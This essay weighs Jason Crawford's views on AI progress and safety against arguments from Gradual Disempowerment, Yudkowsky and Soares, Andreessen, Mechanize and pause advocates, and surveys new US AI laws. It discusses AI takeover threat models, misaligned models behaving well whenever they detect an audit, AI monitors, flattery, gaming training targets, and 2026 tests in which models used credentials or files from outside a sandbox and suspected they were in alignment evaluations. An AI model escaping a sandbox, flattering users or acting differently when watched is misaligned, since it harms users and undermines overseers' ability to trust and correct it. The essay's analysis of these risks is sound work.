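In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people lose their influence by handing work and decisions to AI step by step, rather than in a single takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and those that keep relying on humans lose out to competitors. People could end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase Crawford quotes.

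Crawford replies mainly to the paper's warning that AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for humans to oversee. He compares it to the writer Alvin Toffler's 1965 prediction that accelerating change would "disorient, bewilder, and crush many people". Crawford argues that technology also helps people deal with change, and that AI is perfectly suited to this. It can digest information, monitor events and guide people through a legal system that only professionals and the wealthy can currently navigate.

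This is a good answer to the worry about understanding, but it does not address incentives. A citizen with an excellent AI adviser may understand why her government no longer needs her taxes and still have no way to influence it. Crawford can appeal to ownership, because he expects people to own the economy after they stop working in it. But he also suggests that production may come to depend on capital alone, and people who own little would then have neither wages nor a say in how the economy is run. He might reply that pensioners do not work either, and politicians court them because they vote. Political rights can evidently outlast a person's economic usefulness, at least in a society where most voters still work and expect to grow old.

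AI companies' commercial incentives raise a similar problem. Crawford says that developers must design AI for active learners and managers. He cites Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who reports that students learn less when they use ChatGPT for homework without guidance, but that AI can greatly improve learning when teachers guide its use. Crawford does not explain why a company would build the more demanding product if its customers preferred the easier one. In his February 2026 notes, he quoted Anthropic researchers who had found that users voluntarily hand over their judgement, asking what to do and accepting the answer with little resistance. He also quoted an explanation that chatbots flatter users because companies' tests show people want it. He advised readers to quit complaining and tell ChatGPT what style they prefer, which helps people who dislike flattery but not those who want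 it.

### A hundred assistants for every American

Crawford bases his figure of 100 assistants on an analogy with energy. A labourer produces about 100 watts, and the United States uses roughly 10 kilowatts per person, as if every American had 100 servants doing manual work day and night. He then estimates when the country could also have 100 AI assistants per person.

Crawford takes one human brain to be worth about one petaflop/s, or a million billion calculations a second. Giving 340 million Americans 100 assistants each would therefore require 34 billion petaflop/s. In late 2024 the world's installed Nvidia chips supplied an estimated 3.9 million petaflop/s. He assumes that 40% of this was in use in the United States, which gives 1.56 million petaflop/s, or one "brain" for every 218 Americans. The supply would have to grow about 21,800 times, which takes 14.4 doublings. At ten months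 per doubling, that would take 12 years, so the country would reach the target around the start of 2037.

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the estimate for the brain. If a brain is equivalent to ten times as much computing as Crawford assumes, the date is less than three years later. If each doubling takes 20 months, the date moves to the end of 2048. Electricity could slow the growth. In the second part of the chapter, published on The Roots of Progress, Crawford calculates that 34 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 12 terawatts, while the world now uses about 20 terawatts across all forms of energy. The forecast therefore requires much more efficient chips or an enormous increase in energy supply. Even if the forecast hardware existed, it might not be able to do an assistant's job.

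### Decades or years

In the same chapter Crawford expected the wider change to be slow. Farming spread at about a kilometre a year. Inventors built the first steam engines in the early 1700s, but horses pulled most ploughs and carts until the early 1900s. He thought it would "probably take decades" for AI to transform most sectors of the economy, because people still had to adapt it to each new task and reorganise their work around it.

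Crawford sounded more urgent in March 2026. Some programmers had stopped writing code themselves late the previous year, and in *As we may vibe* he predicted that teams of AI agents would do the work of an entire software firm within "a year or so". One agent would interview the client, and others would design, write and review the program. He expected similar changes in law, accounting, graphic design and consulting, where a job that once took weeks might take hours and cost about a hundredth as much.

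The two forecasts are compatible, since software and paperwork are only part of the economy. But the newer one weakens a reason for the older one. If an agent can interview a client and work out what she needs, people no longer have to do all the adapting themselves. Other writers also disagree about how quickly AI will spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will affect the world gradually, as people turn new methods into applications and adopt them. The AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

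In 2025 Crawford suggested that AI might soon settle all the open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. In his February 2026 notes, he reported that an AI system had proved Fel's conjecture, an open problem from a research paper, and formally verified the proof, all from a one-line instruction. He had pointed out that mathematics lacks many of the obstacles that slow AI down in other fields, because it needs no laboratory experiments and computers can check the proofs.

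Crawford has been more cautious about a "hard takeoff", in which AI would far surpass human abilities in a very short time. He told Babcock that he could not prove it wouldn't happen, but that any such scenario involved a lot of speculation.

### Industrial accidents and misalignment

Anthropic researchers had suggested that a powerful AI might be more of a "hot mess" than a consistent pursuer of the wrong goal, in which case its failures would look like industrial accidents. In his notes of 20 February 2026, Crawford agreed that people had underrated such accidents, but he did not think this made classic misalignment any less worrying. AI systems were rapidly becoming more coherent, he wrote, and a more coherent system is better able to pursue a wrong goal.

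Crawford's proposals work better against accidents than against AI systems with the wrong goals. Small accidents give warning of large ones, and insurers and engineers can learn from them. A system with the wrong goal might behave well whenever it detected an audit, leaving no such record. Crawford's best protection against that is to have different AI systems watch and report on each other. This would work only if developers had already made some of those systems trustworthy and could tell which ones.

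## Where those who would halt AI and those who would speed it up disagree with him

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers using today's methods could not build even one trustworthy superintelligence, meaning a machine smarter than any person. They therefore would not rely on such systems to watch each other. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president.

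Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can train an AI until it behaves as they want, but cannot see what goals it has acquired. They expect those goals to differ from the intended ones, just as evolution produced humans who like ice cream, which nobody could have predicted. In their view, the most efficient way to achieve almost any such goal would not involve keeping people alive, and a superintelligence would win any conflict with humans. They write that if anyone builds one with techniques like the current ones, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

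They want governments to prevent this. *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of the book, says they would ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model.

Crawford's word "defeatism" only partly fits the case for halting AI. Yudkowsky and Soares believe present methods cannot control a superintelligence, but they call the situation "not hopeless" because nobody has built one yet and governments can still prevent it. They acknowledge a problem and propose a solution, so Crawford has to show that his solution is better.

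### The case for speed

Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and he calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. If the same is true of AI, the public would bear nearly all the loss from a delay.

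This is a serious argument, because people rarely notice deaths that a missing invention would have prevented. But Andreessen counts only the lives AI might save, not those a delay might save if AI could also kill people. He lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. His venture capital firm reposted a 2023 podcast about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on 1 January 2026.

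*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the founders of the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), replies to the risk argument. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's good behaviour as very little evidence of good motives. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold nothing of what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They therefore expect training to shape an AI's motives much more reliably than evolution shapes an animal's, as upbringing does a child's. They accept that AI flatters users and games its training targets, but they consider these ordinary faults that developers can correct.

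### Crawford's place in the dispute

Crawford answered the accelerationists a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto came out, in *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, on The Roots of Progress. He loved the spirit of e/acc but found little in it beyond "memes and vibes", and he wanted serious answers about risk, safety and governance. This is a fair criticism of a slogan, but it does not address Andreessen's argument about the harm done by delay, much of which Crawford accepts. Both men regret the stalling of nuclear power and admire David Deutsch, but they disagree about whether managing risk is part of progress or an obstacle to it.

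The essay opens by harshly criticizing effective altruism, including its supposed part in the fight for control of OpenAI in November 2023. Crawford later added notes conceding that he might have misread those events. He also wrote that the essay was not a case against worrying about extinction, so it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

Crawford writes as a member of the pro-technology camp, though his position may look like a midpoint between the two. He addressed his 2023 plea on The Roots of Progress to people who favour technology and are tempted to spend their energy arguing against predictions of doom, and he told them how to pursue a goal they already shared with him.

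In a 2024 dialogue with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, Crawford supported testing models before release, monitoring them in use, and something like responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He opposed any new agency that would have to approve AI systems, and any licensing of chips or training runs. He is therefore close to many safety researchers on engineering, but closer to Andreessen on law. He has also supported the researchers' work by recommending, in *Links and short notes, 2026-01-26*, donations to Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

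Crawford conceded to Collier that society can and should steer which technologies people develop, and he supported work against rare disasters even if it does nothing for everyday problems. But he said the progress movement tends to refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because too much about it is unknown. Collier replied that most of the arguments concern existing technology and the next few years or decades, and that calling such a question unknowable is itself a very strong claim. Refusing to give a probability doesn't favour Crawford's side either, because someone who refuses can't call catastrophe unlikely and has to ask which mistake people could recover from.

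### When one failure could be final

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses the loss of the Viking 1 lander to answer people who expect to correct an advanced AI after building it. In November 1982, when the lander had been working on Mars for six years, NASA engineers sent it new software to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This error destroyed the means the engineers had prepared for fixing errors, and they never regained contact.

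Yudkowsky also describes the $813 million Mars Observer probe. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the relevant physics, but it lost contact three days before the craft was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and accumulated during eleven months in zero gravity, which tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers face a harder version of this problem. They can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then must apply what they learn to systems strong enough to do so. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by first lending him ten, which an intelligent thief would return.

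If humanity gets only one try at making powerful AI safe, Crawford's history of safety is a poor guide, because people survived boiler explosions and car crashes and learned from them. Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be no sharp line between weak AI and unstoppable AI. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar range, where people can notice and correct problems. Collier adds that the one-try claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on AI improving very suddenly, which the book barely defends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but it has taken much longer.

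Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a sudden jump. He points out that the German army entered France battalion by battalion in 1940, and the French still had no time to rebuild their defences. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks gradual change guarantees safety, but gradual change can still improve the odds, because the last safe system may closely resemble the first dangerous one. A reader commented under his essay that the disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's examples do not settle this. If so, neither the certainty in his book's title nor the confidence of Mechanize's founders is justified.

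Both sides can find some support in tests from 2026. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computer environment) and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), reported that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Developers greatly reduced a fault they could measure in a more capable model, as Crawford and Mechanize's founders would hope.

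The UK AI Security Institute ran a different test on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A person who suspects an inspection may behave well only because of it, which is the problem with the ten-dollar loan. But a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does, and the 96% and the 3.1% come from separate tests. Together they do not show that the model was hiding anything, though they make the 3.1% a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes that behaviour harder to predict.

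Improvements in AI behaviour may also be too small. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, finds that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A 3.1% failure rate would be good news for a chatbot but alarming for a system that could do irreversible harm with one failure. Crawford has no special answer to this. His proposals would make early failures easier to catch, but they depend on there being some warning before a serious one.

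### A pause as a solution

Crawford does not reject pauses in principle. In *A conversation about progress and safety*, on The Roots of Progress, he said that the biologists' moratorium of the 1970s seemed to have gone "pretty well", and noted that it had not led to a ban on genetic engineering. He also suggested, without a strong opinion, that gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, might be a "clear loss". He is apparently willing to see people forgo research that does more harm than good.

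Crawford is suspicious of a pause on AI. He told Collier that people often call for steering technology without working out what to do in a particular field, and that these calls turn into general demands to slow or halt progress. He thought this was already happening with AI. He also feared that enforcing limits on computing would need "a draconian global tracking regime".

Some people who want a pause have since become more specific. In July 2026, Semafor reported on *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards. The project's head, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want the benefits, a view close to Crawford's. The plan specifies who should stop,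 what they should stop and what they should do in the meantime, so it can't be dismissed as a generic demand.

Crawford's worry about enforcement remains. The biologists of the 1970s were a small profession and stopped voluntarily, but AI companies and governments are racing each other and would want proof that their rivals had stopped too. Castro (2025) warns in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind, and prefers incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. A joint pause would reduce that danger, but only if each country could check on the other, which might require some of the surveillance Crawford fears. The two governments have at least begun a dialogue on AI, according to the AI Safety Newsletter (2026).

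A pause would also let people die whom AI could have saved, as Andreessen argues, but the strength of this argument against pausing depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a one-year pause would lead to a million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000. Anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, and that a pause would reduce it even slightly, should therefore accept the delay. But people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether a pause would reduce the danger or increase it.

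Crawford is unlikely to argue this way. He gives no probability of catastrophe, and he told Collier that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. His own standard still allows a pause, since he calls safety part of progress and wants people to match their caution to the risk. He could support one if its advocates explained what researchers would learn during it, when it would end and how to enforce it without the surveillance he objects to. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably find those terms too lenient, because they expect present methods to fail and would not resume on a fixed date.

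### The political argument

In his 2023 plea, Crawford also gave technology's supporters a tactical reason to take safety seriously, calling it "the only politically viable path". He argued that people who deny real risks lose credibility, that a worried public will want something done, and that governments will adopt someone else's plan if technologists don't offer one that allows development to continue.

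He thought the United States might create an agency to approve every AI system, which could stall progress for decades, as had happened with nuclear power. Or it might let companies release AI in small steps, as it had with self-driving cars. Microsoft had already called for a new government agency, so even the industry was not united behind the second option.

Three states have since passed laws that look more like the second. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's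 SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws rely on disclosure, reporting and audits instead of official approval before release. The published safety frameworks they require are much like the responsible scaling policies Crawford had endorsed.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the kind of programme Crawford had warned about. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

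So far this record fits Crawford's forecast, but it cannot show that he was right about the cause. Legislators might have chosen moderate laws because companies lobbied them or because stricter bills lacked votes, regardless of what technologists admitted about risk. There is no way to test what legislators would have done if the industry had denied every danger.

The word "only" is also doubtful. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a US poll alongside its call for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reported that 5% of Americans supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence,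 because someone can reject unregulated development, or have no opinion, without opposing the race. But if the 5% is even roughly right, a very unpopular policy had lasted more than two years after Crawford wrote his plea. People who dismissed the risks could apparently get their way while few voters made AI a priority.

That may now be changing. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the 2026 midterm elections favoured candidates who back AI regulation. If voters have begun to act on their worries, Crawford's advice may be more useful to technologists in the next few years than it was in 2023. But it would not help them judge whether the laws are adequate. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with him about what legislators will pass and still expect those laws to fail, because a company can publish its safety framework and report every incident without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

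Casar has since narrowed his immediate aim. In November 2026 he said a priority for the next Congress was to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a ban would target a particular activity, so Crawford could judge that activity as he judged gain-of-function research, by asking whether the risk outweighs the benefit.
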